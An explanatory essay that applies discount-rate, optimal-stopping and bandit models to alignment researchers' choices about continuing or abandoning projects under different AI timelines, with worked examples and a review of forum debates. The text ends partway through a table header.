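# AI timelines as the discount rate and deadline in decisions to continue or abandon alignment research

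## How a belief about when AI arrives becomes a discount rate or a deadline

AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of the field prepares for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape civilisation, and this preparation helps only if it is ready in time. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so a researcher's timeline is a probability distribution over possible arrival dates. A ten-year project may be a sensible bet for someone who expects transformative AI in thirty years, but a poor one for someone who expects it in three. Economics and optimal stopping theory offer a standard way to make this reasoning exact, by treating the timeline as either a discount rate or a deadline.

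A researcher who has spent two years on an alignment project without a result may have a wrong idea, or may be four months from success. The lack of a result alone doesn't show which. Steinhardt reports in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* that he made little progress for over a year, then changed how he worked and completed a project every four months on average. The researcher needs a stopping rule, which determines whether to continue or abandon the project given what the work has revealed so far. "Stop if the next experiment fails too" is one example. The two years already spent matter only for what they taught. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance and value of success, weighed against the time still needed, beat the best other use of that time.

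Dropping a good idea can be the right call under such a rule. In *Learning When to Quit*, Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2018) followed some 16,000 proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that writes the internet's technical standards. At each round the proposers could revise, publish or give up, and only 24% of the proposals were published. The economists fitted a stopping model to these choices. They estimated that a good idea had about a 17% chance per revision of the breakthrough that would show it to be good, and that proposers abandoned about two-thirds of good ideas. Giving up on a good idea could still make sense, because even a publishable idea usually had a modest payoff and the engineers had other things to do.

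A researcher who continues gains information, among other things. Exploring means trying approaches to learn how good they are, while exploiting means using the one that looks best now. Exploration takes effort now and brings benefits later, so its value depends on how much time remains to use what is learned. In the mathematical models, the discount factor determines how long it makes sense to explore before switching to exploitation (Goel, Khanna and Null, 2013, *The Ratio Index for Budgeted Learning, with Applications*). An AI timeline is one way to set that factor.

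### Why the arrival date works like a discount rate

Suppose a research result is worth V if it exists before transformative AI arrives and nothing if it comes afterwards. If the project will deliver the result at time t, the result's expected value is V × S(t), where S(t) is the "survival probability", the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by t. If the finishing date is uncertain, the researcher averages S over the possible finishing dates.

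That is the whole trick, and it holds for stopping problems in general. Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues (2026), in *Grab It Before It's Gone*, study an observer who watches a noisy signal of whether a reward is good or bad and may claim it only before a random deadline. Their illustration is a company interviewing a candidate who may accept another offer at any moment. The first step of their solution removes the deadline from the problem and multiplies the reward by the probability that the deadline has not yet passed. They also show that it makes no difference whether the observer can see the deadline pass. (After it has passed nothing pays anyway, so the only plan worth making is the plan for the case in which it hasn't.)

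The same weighting appears in models of AI safety funding. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) model preparation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. For each year, they multiply the probability that AGI arrives in that year by the probability of a good outcome given how prepared the world is by then, and they add up the products. A research result that appears in year five can help only if AGI arrives after that. If it raises the probability of a good outcome by the same amount in every later year, it adds that amount times the probability that AGI arrives after year five, which is S(5) again.

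To get from S(t) to a discount rate takes one more assumption. The hazard rate is the chance per year that transformative AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. Let it be constant and call it h. Over a very short stretch of time, of length d, the chance of arrival is about hd and the chance of no arrival is 1 − hd. Cut the interval from now to t into n equal stretches. AI must fail to arrive in every one of them, which has probability (1 − ht/n)^n, and as n grows this expression tends to

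S(t) = e^(−ht).

A discount factor is the weight on a benefit at time t relative to the same benefit now, and a discount rate is the speed at which that weight falls. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, gives the factor for a constant rate r as e^(−rt). The probability of reaching time t under a constant hazard h has the same form, e^(−ht). So a researcher who faces that hazard and a researcher who faces no hazard but discounts later results at rate h give the same weight to every finishing date and will make the same choices between projects. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, shows that this holds for rewards in general, since a known, constant hazard rate implies exponential discounting for anyone who is risk-neutral, meaning anyone who goes by expected value. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*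 gives the example of lenders, who charge interest to match the risk of default.

Events other than AI's arrival can also make a slow project pointless. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, notes that there may be nobody around to face the later risks, or that unforeseen events may ruin long preparations, and calls this the catastrophe-rate component of a discount rate. Cook and Corlouer include a separate rate for such events, 2% a year in their standard case. Independent hazard rates add, because multiplying e^(−ht) by e^(−dt) gives e^(−(h+d)t), so including these events makes only a small correction when the AI timeline is short.

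### Converting a median into a rate

People usually state a timeline as a median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that AI has arrived. Under a constant hazard the median m satisfies e^(−hm) = 1/2, so

h = ln 2 / m ≈ 0.693 / m.

| Median arrival | Hazard rate, and so discount rate | Chance of arrival in the next year | Weight on a result five years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69% a year | 50% | 0.03 |
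| 3 years | 23% a year | 21% | 0.31 |
| 10 years | 6.9% a year | 6.7% | 0.71 |
| 30 years | 2.3% a year | 2.3% | 0.89 |

The second and third columns differ because a hazard rate is not quite the same as a yearly probability. The rate applies at each instant to the remaining probability that AI has not yet arrived, which shrinks during the year, so a hazard rate of 69% a year gives a 50% chance of arrival within the year. For long timelines, the two figures are nearly equal.

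Some writers instead use the yearly probability that transformative AI (TAI) arrives as the discount rate. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a post addressed to the charity evaluator GiveWell, solves (1 − x)^18 = 0.5 for a median 18 years away and gets 3.8% a year; a median 37 years away gives 1.9%. (Both medians come from 2022 forecasts and are included only to show the arithmetic.) The post calls the constant rate naive and would put less of the probability on the early years. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a forecasting model that also uses a constant rate, treating each calendar year as one trial at building AGI with the same unknown probability of success.

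These rates are very high by the standards of other fields. According to Greaves, the dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over how much climate mitigation is worth paying for is due almost entirely to the difference between discount rates of 1.4% and 5%. When an alignment researcher's median estimate for AI's arrival moves from ten years away to three, their discount rate rises from about 7% to 23%. A result five years away keeps 78% of its weight at 5% a year, but less than a third at 23%.

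### What the rate does not mean

The term "discount rate" often suggests that someone cares less about the future. That describes one rate economists use, the rate of pure time preference, which gives less weight to people's well-being merely because it comes later. Many philosophers and economists think this rate should be zero. The basic argument, in Greaves's survey, is impartiality: curing a headache is equally valuable in any year.

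Discounting by a hazard rate does not require valuing future people less. A researcher who cares about a person born in 2200 exactly as much as about a neighbour should still discount at 23% a year if the median estimate for AI's arrival is three years away and the hazard is constant. The discount depends on when the research is finished, not on when its benefits arrive. A result finished next year that improves the following thousand years is discounted for only one year, even if most of the benefit comes centuries later.

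Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, defends discount rates that represent the probability that a choice will make no difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit had objected that such a rate, even when it gives the right numbers, misdescribes the moral view behind it, because it makes remote consequences sound less important when they are only less likely. Mintz-Woo replies that the rate is only a weight for calculating present value and implies nothing about what later outcomes are worth. Parfit's objection is still a fair warning about language, because two researchers who both speak of "discounting the future" may disagree about ethics or only about a forecast.

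Mintz-Woo places two conditions on the shortcut. First, the choice must not affect the probability of the event that cuts off the benefit. Second, it must not affect the value of the world after that event. For the researcher with the two-year-old project, the first condition requires that the project neither hasten nor delay transformative AI. The second requires that, once transformative AI arrives, an unfinished project be worth no more than one never begun.

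The first condition can fail even when a project has no effect on the date, because its prospects and the date may share a cause. A technique that works only on systems like today's is more likely to succeed if transformative AI is built from such systems, and in that case AI may also come sooner. Campbell and colleagues allow for this kind of link, as when a strong job candidate leaves the market faster than a weak one. Their solution then needs one survival curve for good rewards and another for bad ones. The second condition can fail too. A commenter on the GiveWell post observed that transformative AI might take years to affect the poorest countries, so the full probability of its arrival could be too high a discount rate for aid that still helps in the meantime. The rate should likewise be lower for research that keeps some value after AI arrives.

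### The hard deadline

A hard deadline gives full weight to every result before a fixed date and none to any result after it. The equivalent hazard rate is zero until that date and infinite at it. In *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*, a paper on choosing among options of unknown worth, Yao (2006) calls this pattern and a steadily shrinking weight the two most important ways to discount a sequence of rewards.

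The two patterns treat the passing of time differently. A constant hazard has no memory. If two years go by without transformative AI, a researcher who believed in a three-year median at the start still has a median of three years from today, and the discount rate has not moved. A researcher who believed in a deadline at three years now has one year left. (Real forecasts seldom fit either pattern exactly.)

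Suppose a researcher must choose between two projects, with invented numbers for their values and durations. The quick project has one stage and is worth 1 if it succeeds in time. The long shot has five stages that must be done in order, and it is worth 3. Each stage takes a year on average, with an exponentially distributed duration, so an unfinished stage is equally likely to be completed in the next month however long it has already taken. The long shot has no value until its last stage is complete. Economists have long studied projects like this. Grossman and Shapiro's *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* describes research that makes measurable progress but yields no return until it is finished, and gives writing a journal article as one example.

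Take the constant hazard first. During any stage two clocks are running. The stage finishes at a rate of 1 a year and AI arrives at a rate of h a year. The chance that the stage finishes first is its share of the total rate, 1/(1+h). Neither clock has a memory, so the race starts afresh at every stage, and the chance of finishing k stages before AI arrives is

(1/(1+h))^k.

With a median of three years, h is 0.231 and the chance of getting through one stage is 0.812, so the quick project is worth 0.81. The long shot must get through five stages in a row, which has probability 0.354. Multiplying that by its value of three gives 1.06, so the researcher should choose the long shot.

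Now suppose the same researcher is certain that AI arrives exactly three years from now. The researcher could truthfully describe either this belief or the earlier one as "three-year timelines". The quick project is ready by then with probability 1 − e^(−3), so it is worth 0.95. For the long shot, the number of stages the researcher could complete in three years follows a Poisson distribution with mean 3, and the chance of completing at least five is only 0.185. The long shot is therefore worth 0.55, and the quick project is clearly the better choice.

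| Median (constant hazard) or date (deadline) | Quick project, constant hazard | Long shot, constant hazard | Quick project, deadline | Long shot, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 3 years | 0.81 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 10 years | 0.94 | 2.15 | 1.00 | 2.91 |
| 30 years | 0.98 | 2.68 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The reversal comes from the late half of the distribution. A constant hazard with a three-year median leaves a 31% chance that AI takes more than five years and a 10% chance that it takes more than ten. About 95% of the long shot's probability of success comes from futures in which AI arrives after year three, and a deadline at year three rules out all of those futures. At ten years, the long shot does better under the deadline, which guarantees ten full years before AI arrives, than under the constant hazard, which carries a 29% chance that AI arrives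 within five. With these numbers, the long shot beats the quick project under a constant hazard if the median exceeds about 2.2 years, but under a deadline only if the date is more than about 3.8 years away. Between those figures, the long shot is the better choice under a constant hazard and the quick project is the better choice under a deadline.

"Three years" is ambiguous, since it could be a median or a mean. A constant hazard with a three-year median has a mean of 4.3 years, because of the long tail. If the mean is three years instead, h becomes one third, the quick project is worth 0.75, the long shot is worth 0.71, and the reversal disappears. Goel and colleagues make the same conversion, pairing a horizon of n steps with a discount factor of 1 − 1/n, which is equivalent to a one-in-n chance of being cut off at each step. They prove that a policy designed for that discount factor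 earns at least a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff when the researcher has a budget of n experiments and must then pick a winner. That guarantee is useful for an algorithm, but it still allows the ranking of two close projects to change.

This simplified example assumes that both projects are sure to succeed given enough time, which is not true of any real long shot. It also assumes that the researcher chooses one project and does nothing afterwards. If the researcher could do both in turn, it would be better under the three-year median to do the quick project first, for a total of 1.67 against 1.35. That order delays the long shot by only one stage, while the reverse order delays the quick project by five.

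With those limits in mind, suppose the researcher who is two years in is working on the long shot and could start the quick project today instead, and AI has not arrived. Under the constant hazard, the long shot is still worth 1.06 with no stages complete, and more with each completed stage, so the researcher should continue regardless of progress. Under the deadline, one year remains, and a fresh quick project is worth 0.63. The long shot is worth 0.24 with three stages to go and 0.79 with two, so the researcher should continue only if at least three of the five stages are already done.

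## The view that short timelines favour known approaches

The running example favours the long shot by assuming that it is sure to succeed given enough time, and that the researcher stops work after one quick project. Without these two simplifications, the case for exploiting when timelines are short is much stronger. Exploiting here means working on known approaches, whose methods already exist and whose payoff is near and fairly predictable.

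### When to give up on an idea that may be bad

Economists study this kind of choice with a "two-armed bandit", a problem in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options and learns about an option only by using it. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analyse a version with a safe option, which pays a steady s a year, and a risky one. The person doesn't know at the start whether the risky option is good or bad. If it is bad, it never pays. If it is good, it produces successes at random moments, at a rate of λ a year, and pays an average of g a year, which is more than s. A single success proves that the option is good, and the person then stays with it. An earlier discussion paper with the same title, by Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), gives a crucial proof in a paper as one example of such conclusive news.

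For example, suppose the known approach produces one quick result a year, worth 1 (s = 1). If the risky idea is good, it produces a success worth 6 about every two years (λ = 0.5), for an average of 3 a year (g = 3). The researcher starts out 40% confident that the idea is good.

Each month without a success is only weak evidence against the idea, because even a good idea goes without a success in most months. By Bayes' rule, t years of work without a success multiply the odds that the idea is good by e^(−λt). If the researcher started with a 40% belief that the idea is good, or odds of 2 to 3, two years without a success multiply those odds by 0.37 and lower the belief to 20%.

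Whether that is enough to go on with depends on the timeline. Suppose the researcher is about to quit and considers working on the risky idea for one more short stretch, of length d. The known approach would have paid sd in that time. The risky idea pays gpd on average, where p is the current belief, so the stretch costs (s − gp)d. In return, there is a probability pλd of a success, after which the researcher earns g a year instead of s. At a discount rate r, an extra g − s a year for ever is worth (g − s)/r now. (With r equal to the hazard rate, this is the expected gain before transformative AI arrives.) The researcher is indifferent when the cost equals the benefit:

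s − gp = pλ(g − s)/r.

Solving for p, and writing μ for r/λ, gives the cut-off

p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs).

This is the formula in the 2003 paper. The researcher should work on the risky idea when the belief is above p* and leave it for good when the belief is below p*. Looking only one short step ahead gives the right answer here because the belief can only fall without a success, so a researcher who isn't willing to take one more step now won't be willing to take the next one either.

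| Median arrival | Belief at which the researcher quits | Years of work before quitting, starting from 40% | Chance of quitting if the idea is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2% | 6.8 | 3% |
| 10 years | 6% | 4.8 | 9% |
| 3 years | 14% | 2.9 | 24% |
| 1 year | 23% | 1.7 | 44% |

The last column is the chance that a good idea produces no success before the researcher gives up, supposing that AI hasn't arrived by then. Cripps and colleagues point out that such mistakes are part of the best strategy, and that they become rarer as the researcher becomes more patient. With a one-year median, the researcher should accept throwing away almost half of all good ideas of this kind. (The internet engineers in the study by Ganglmair and colleagues threw away an even larger share.)

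If the median is one year, the researcher two years in with a belief of 20% should have quit four months ago. If it is three years, they should work for about eleven more months before quitting, and if it is ten years, for nearly three more years. A researcher who cared only about the immediate payoff would quit when their belief fell to s/g, which is 33% here. The cut-off rises towards s/g as the discount rate grows and falls towards zero as it shrinks.

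The timeline enters the formula only through μ, the ratio of the discount rate to the rate of successes. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for ideas with slow feedback much more than the case for uncertain ideas. Suppose the risky idea, if good, still yields 3 a year, but through successes that come twice a year and are worth 1.5 each. With a three-year median timeline, the researcher now quits when the probability that the idea is good falls to 5%, after only 1.3 years without a success, and abandons 8% of good ideas instead of 24%. An alignment researcher with short timelines can reasonably try quite unlikely ideas if a few months are enough to test them.

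Teams should also give up at a lower belief than individuals. When N people work on the same kind of risky idea and share what they find, they all know to stay with it if one of them succeeds. Cripps and colleagues show that the group's best cut-off comes from replacing μ + 1 in the formula with μ + N. Five people with a three-year median should give up when their belief falls to 4%. That takes about 1.1 years, or 5.5 person-years of work, compared with 2.9 person-years for a researcher working alone. This cut-off assumes that they all want the group to do well. If each person cares only about their own payoff, everyone has a reason to leave the risky work to somebody else, and Keller and colleagues show that the group then experiments too little. Which case is closer to alignment research depends on how much researchers care about the field's results compared with their own publications.

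### The Gittins index

Most researchers have several uncertain ideas to choose from, and comparing every possible order of trying them quickly becomes impractical. The Gittins index, named after the mathematician John Gittins, gives each option a score that depends on that option alone, and the researcher works on the option with the highest score. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes this as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. In *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, Weber (2013) uses a reward at a fixed, known rate as the certain option. The index is the rate at which a person would be indifferent between taking that reward and starting on the uncertain option with the freedom to leave it later. Weber's examples include a researcher dividing time among favourite open problems.

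The risky idea's index comes out of the same equation as the cut-off. Solving for s instead of p gives

index = pg(μ + 1)/(μ + p).

If the researcher believes the idea has a 40% chance of being good, it yields 1.2 a year on average. Its index is 2.8 for a median timeline of thirty years, 2.5 for ten years, 2.0 for three years and 1.6 for one year. With a thirty-year median, the researcher should prefer the risky idea to any known approach that yields less than 2.8 a year, which is more than twice the idea's average yield. The excess over 1.2 is a bonus for uncertainty, which exists because the researcher can abandon the idea if it proves bad and continue if it proves good.

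The bonus shrinks as timelines shorten because a higher discount rate reduces the later benefit of learning but not what is given up now to get it. The same happens for other kinds of uncertainty. For an option whose unknown average payoff follows a bell curve, Yao's formula, slightly rearranged, gives the index as the expected payoff plus a bonus of √v × f(v/c), where v measures the uncertainty, c is the discount rate and f is a function that never decreases. Raising c lowers v/c, so the bonus can only stay the same or fall.

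A hard deadline has a similar effect. With a deadline τ years away, a success brings the extra g − s a year for only τ years, so (g − s)τ replaces (g − s)/r in the indifference equation. At any given moment, a deadline τ years away therefore gives the same cut-off as a hazard rate of 1/τ. Unlike the constant hazard rate, however, 1/τ rises as the deadline approaches. A researcher who starts at 40% with AI certain to arrive in exactly three years should quit after 1.6 years, compared with 2.9 years under a three-year median. The bonus disappears as the last round approaches because there is no later round in which to use what the researcher learns. Lattimore (2015) also notes this disappearance for the bell-curve case in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*.

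Always working on the option with the highest index is optimal under geometric discounting, where each period counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, as it does under a constant hazard rate. The options must also be independent and must not change while nobody works on them.

Weber shows why by swapping the order of two neighbouring projects. Delaying a project by a year multiplies all of its later payoffs by the same factor, so its value relative to the time it takes stays the same. The ranking of the projects therefore never changes merely because time has passed, and moving the higher-ranked project forward always helps. A deadline breaks this argument, because a project that the researcher sets aside for a year has one year less in which to pay off, and its index falls even though nobody has worked on it.

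Lattimore gives an example with two rounds. Option A has an expected payoff of zero and a variance of 1, and option B has half that variance. With two rounds to go, the bonus is 0.195 for A and 0.113 for B, so the index rule picks B whenever B's expected payoff is above about 0.082. The best plan picks B only above about 0.116. Between those two figures, the index rule picks B even though trying the more uncertain option first would be better. *Computing a Classic Index for Finite-Horizon Bandits* explains that, with a deadline, the finite-horizon index is exactly right for one uncertain option against a known one, but only a rule of thumb for several uncertain options. Still, in Lattimore's simulations with two options and short horizons, the index rule and the best policy behaved almost identically. For an alignment researcher, who has to guess at p, g and λ anyway, this error probably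 matters less than errors in those guesses.

### What a long shot must be worth when quick results add up

In the bandit model, the known approach already yields a reward every year. The comparison between the one-stage quick project and the five-stage long shot changes a great deal if their rewards can repeat too. Suppose each stage still takes a year on average, but a researcher who finishes a quick project starts another, and every quick result adds its full value to the total.

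Under a constant hazard h, an endless run of quick projects produces 1/h results on average before AI arrives. With a three-year median that is 4.3 results. The researcher who takes on the long shot first gets nothing until all five stages are complete, which happens before AI arrives with probability 1/(1 + h)^5. At that point the researcher collects the long shot's worth, W, and goes back to quick projects, which are again worth 1/h. The two plans are equally good when

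(W + 1/h) / (1 + h)^5 = 1/h, so that W = ((1 + h)^5 − 1)/h.

| Median arrival | Quick results the long shot must be worth |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 5.2 |
| 10 years | 5.7 |
| 3 years | 7.9 |
| 1 year | 18.6 |

Ranking the projects by Weber's index for jobs that pay on completion gives the same answer.

As h goes to zero, the required worth goes to 5, because five quick results fit into the time the long shot takes. The long shot worth 3, which beat a single quick project under a three-year median, now loses at all four medians and would lose even if AI never arrived. Under the three-year median, a long shot had to be worth only 2.3 to beat one quick project, but it has to be worth 7.9 to beat a run of them. Much of that increase comes from letting quick results add up, regardless of when AI arrives. The rest comes from the timeline, whose effect is moderate at a three-year median and severe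 at a one-year median.

The fewer stages a long shot has left, the less it must be worth to justify continuing. With k stages left, it must be worth ((1 + h)^k − 1)/h, which under a three-year median is 3.7 for three stages, 2.2 for two and 1 for one. The researcher who is two years into a long shot worth 3 should therefore finish it if no more than two stages remain, and otherwise switch. This decision is the same under all four medians in the table, so the researcher does not need to choose between them.

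These figures also depend on the tenth quick result being worth as much as the first, but people tend to do the best quick projects early. The bar for a long shot is a multiple of what the next quick result is worth, so it falls as quick work gets less valuable. Under a three-year median, the long shot worth 3 becomes the better choice once the next quick result is worth less than 0.38. A researcher deciding whether to stay with known approaches should look at what the next known project would add, which may be much less than known projects have added so far.

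### The argument in alignment research

Kajus, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, describes as standard the view that short timelines call for research that pays off quickly, such as AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, defended this view more fully in the same discussion. He was replying to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025), which argues that future AI systems could take over unfinished research. Segerie accepts that giving such a system a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than giving it nothing, but he thinks short timelines reduce the usefulness of long-horizon research "by probably a factor of 10".

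Segerie's main reason is that, if transformative AI is months or a few years away, deep theory takes time away from making current language models safer, monitoring them, and working on governance and policy. In terms of the bandit model, he is in effect saying that s, the reward from the safe option, is high. He is "highly skeptical" that theoretical moonshots offer more at the margin.

Segerie doesn't derive the factor of ten, but the break-even formula provides a check on it. Shortening the median from thirty years to three raises the five-stage project's break-even value from 5.2 quick results to 7.9, a factor of only 1.5. For a project with twenty such stages, the break-even value rises from about 25 to about 272, a factor of eleven. So his figure is about right for research that would take people two decades, but much too high for research that would take them five years. The calculation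 assumes that unfinished work has no value, which Nesov disputes, so even for the twenty-year project it gives the strongest case for exploiting.

Segerie also warns that current theoretical work may point in the wrong direction, in which case handing it to future AI systems could entrench bad ideas. In the bandit model, this means p may be low, which would count against the work on any timeline. Segerie adds that people who have worked for years on long-horizon theory have a motive to find reasons why it still matters. That's a fair concern, but people who have worked for years on experiments with current models have a similar motive to believe that time is short.

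Jacob Cannell drew a similar conclusion from the history of technology in a 2022 comment on *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022). He argues that contributions to a breakthrough arrive roughly in order of abstraction, with scientists exploring the basic ideas early and research engineers completing the work. Others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers were testing their aircraft, and by that stage it was too late to influence the aeroplane through theory. If AGI is less than ten years away, then "most all the key early exploratory theoretical work is already done". Cannell therefore advises against starting a research career that will produce nothing for five years. If AGI is less than five years away, he suggests becoming more of a research engineer, or getting to know the people who will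 matter.

Cannell's argument depends on lead time, the time needed to put a finished idea to use in real AI systems. Theory has a long lead time, so it has to be done early. How much this matters depends on what "less than ten years" means. Suppose a theory takes five years to develop and ten more to reach practice. It is worthless if ten years is a hard deadline. If ten years is instead the median under a constant hazard, the theory keeps 35% of its value, because there is a 35% chance that AI will take more than fifteen years.

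The comparison with aviation also has a weak point. The Wright brothers could skip the theory because somebody else had already done it. Cannell's examples of finished theory, such as Bayesian statistics and optimisation, are the foundations for building AGI, and it doesn't follow that the foundations for aligning it are finished too.

Another commenter on the same post, Daniel Paleka, argues that if AI comes within ten years, the first dangerous systems are more likely to resemble current ones. This matters for fields such as interpretability, which studies the internal workings of AI models, because methods that work on today's transformer models might fail completely on a different design. Short timelines would then raise the value of known approaches directly, as well as discounting the alternatives. In his reply, johnswentworth agrees that the design of the first powerful systems is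 highly relevant, but thinks people should forecast that design directly instead of inferring it from a date.

A commenter called sudo draws the contrast between the two kinds of work most plainly. Some alignment strategies, such as working out what it means for something to be an agent, need a lot of time and might pay off enormously. Others pay off in small steps, such as better ways of confining an AI system, which might buy a few weeks. Paying engineers to build the best current idea into commercial models might be a waste on long timelines, sudo writes, and very important on short ones. (Teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved towards work with nearer payoffs.)

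The same commenter compares this to self-driving cars, where special road markings and detailed maps quickly produce an impressive demonstration, but a general solution takes much longer. In response, johnswentworth objects that good foundational work is also useful along the way, since it removes obstacles that many approaches share. If so, the long shot would produce useful results before the last of its five stages, and the break-even figures above are too high for it.

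### If results do not add up

The cut-off, the index and the break-even table all depend on payoffs that accrue during the research and add up. Guha and Munagala (2013), in *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, point out that index rules require the reward from working on an option not to depend on when the work happens. They list several ordinary situations that violate this condition. In one, a person sees several advertisements and only the most influential one gets credit for the sale. In another, every round but the last is for exploration, and only the final choice earns a reward. In such problems the standard index rules may not be clearly defined or may have only poor guarantees.

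Scully and Terenin give an example in which the best order of work changes because only one result can be kept. A searcher holds a prize worth 10 and can open one or both of two boxes for 1 each. The first box contains 14 with probability one half, and the second contains 18 with probability one fifth. Otherwise they are empty. After the cost of opening, the first box is worth 6 on average and the second is worth 2.6, so if the searcher could keep every prize, it would be better to open the first box first. But the searcher can keep only one prize, and the best plan is to open the second box first, then the first box if the second is empty. This plan is worth 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order. It is slightly better to try the less likely prize first because 18 adds 8 to what the searcher already has, while 14 adds only 4. Weber mentions the search for a research project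 to focus on as one application of this problem.

The benefits of some alignment results plausibly add up. A monitoring tool may catch failures that a better training method doesn't prevent, so a system with both is safer than one with either alone. Other results overlap. If two monitoring tools catch the same failures, the second adds little. If the outcome depends entirely on the one method in use when transformative AI arrives, a quick result that a better method has replaced by then contributes nothing.

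## The view that researchers should explore until implementation must begin

If only the method in use when transformative AI arrives matters, a quick result has no value of its own, so researchers have less reason to settle for one. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, went further in 2022 and argued that timelines are mostly irrelevant to choosing which alignment research to do.

His argument rests on his estimate that, at any given moment, a team could implement the best current alignment idea, run some basic tests and deploy it within about 18 months. Until AI is that close, researchers should look for better ideas and improve their understanding, through theory, experiments or engineering, whichever teaches them more. On this view, a timeline sets the deadline for switching from exploring to implementing but does not act as a discount rate before then, so someone who expects AI in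 10 years should do the same work today as someone who expects it in 100.

Wentworth bases the 18-month figure on a rule of thumb that relatively complicated software projects generally take about that long. He says those that take longer have usually run into an unsolved research problem or bad management. He means the figure as an upper bound, since he thinks the true lead time is probably under six months but that people tend to underestimate how long projects take. He uses a horizon of about five years for recruitment and mentoring because a talented beginner may need three to five years of study before contributing much.

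Under this rule of thumb, an idea that competent engineers can't implement in 18 months still needs research. That explains much of Wentworth's disagreement with Jacob Cannell, who pointed out that the theory of flight came decades before the aeroplane. Cannell counts those decades as lead time, whereas Wentworth would count most of them as exploration.

### When only the final choice counts

The mathematical counterpart of Wentworth's argument is "best-arm identification with a fixed budget". A researcher has n trials to divide among K options of unknown worth, and each trial gives a noisy measurement of one option. After the last trial, the researcher recommends one option, and only its worth counts. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, use two examples to show how this differs from the ordinary bandit problem. A trial of treatments for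 a severe disease fits the ordinary problem, because every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers for it. When a company tests skin creams, how well the bad ones work on the testers hardly matters, because it will sell only the winner.

The loss from a wrong final choice is the "simple regret", the gap between the best option's average payoff and that of the recommended one. The "cumulative regret" is the sum of the corresponding gaps over all the trials. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved that the tighter a strategy's guarantee on cumulative regret, the larger its simple regret must be on some problems. Suppose the best option does badly in its first few trials through bad luck. A strategy designed to earn good payoffs along the way soon leaves it and rarely returns to correct the mistake. With a large budget,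 such a strategy's simple regret shrinks only as a power of the number of trials, while trying all options equally often makes it shrink exponentially.

Audibert and colleagues' Successive Rejects method drops the worst-looking option at the end of each stage, on a schedule set by the budget. With four ideas and a budget of 42 trials, the researcher tries each idea six times and drops the one with the lowest average. The remaining three get two more trials each, and the researcher drops another. The last two get four more each, and the researcher chooses the one with the higher average. This uses only 38 trials because the formula leaves a margin for rounding. With a budget of 23, the stages give each remaining idea three, one and two trials. A smaller budget shortens every stage, but the researcher still explores until the end. In the ordinary bandit problem, by contrast, a shorter horizon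 reduces the bonus for trying uncertain options.

*Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) later proved that methods of this kind are essentially optimal when nobody knows in advance how hard the options are to tell apart. But the guarantees require far more trials than most alignment researchers will have. For four ideas with payoffs between 0 and 1, where the best beats each of the others by 0.3 on average, Audibert and colleagues' formula gives no guarantee below about 130 trials. It takes about 340 trials to guarantee at most a 5% chance of error, which is 28 years of work if each trial takes a month. The real chance of error may be much lower than the guarantee, but the theorems don't show that a researcher with a dozen trials should follow this schedule.

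Bubeck and colleagues found that, with a moderate budget of trials, a strategy designed for cumulative regret can make a better final choice than testing every option equally, especially when there are many options. Equal testing spreads the trials too thinly, while the cumulative-regret strategy soon concentrates on the best candidates. So a researcher with many ideas and little time should narrow the field early, even if only the final choice counts. How early is still an open question, according to *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026).

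Bubeck and colleagues also allow for a researcher who doesn't know how many trials there will be. After each trial the researcher names a favourite, and the latest favourite goes into use when a stopping signal arrives. If the favourite can be used immediately, this setting supports Wentworth's view even when the date is unknown. But an alignment idea that takes 18 months to implement would need the signal 18 months before AI arrives.

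### Known and unknown arrival dates

If AI is known to arrive in T years and implementation takes L years, the researcher should explore for T − L years and then implement the best idea found. If exploring turns up good ideas at a rate of a per year, the chance of having one after x years is 1 − e^(−ax). With a = 0.5, a good idea turns up every two years on average. If AI arrives in ten years and L is 1.5, the researcher explores for 8.5 years and has a 99% chance of finding a good idea. If AI arrives in three years, the researcher explores for only 1.5 years and the chance falls to 53%. As Wentworth says, today's work is the same in both cases.

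With an unknown date, waiting has a cost. Under a constant hazard rate h, a plan to explore for x years and then implement succeeds with probability

(1 − e^(−ax)) × e^(−h(x + L)).

The first factor is the chance of having found a good idea, and the second is the chance that AI has not arrived before the implementation is finished. One more year of exploring raises the first factor and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives ae^(−ax) = h(1 − e^(−ax)), and therefore

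x = (1/a) ln(1 + a/h).

The lead time L drops out of the formula because it multiplies the value of every plan by the same factor, e^(−hL). A longer lead time makes success less likely but doesn't change the best time to switch. The timeline remains in the formula through h.

| Median arrival | Best time to explore (a = 0.5) | Chance of a good idea by then | Chance of success with an 18-month lead time |
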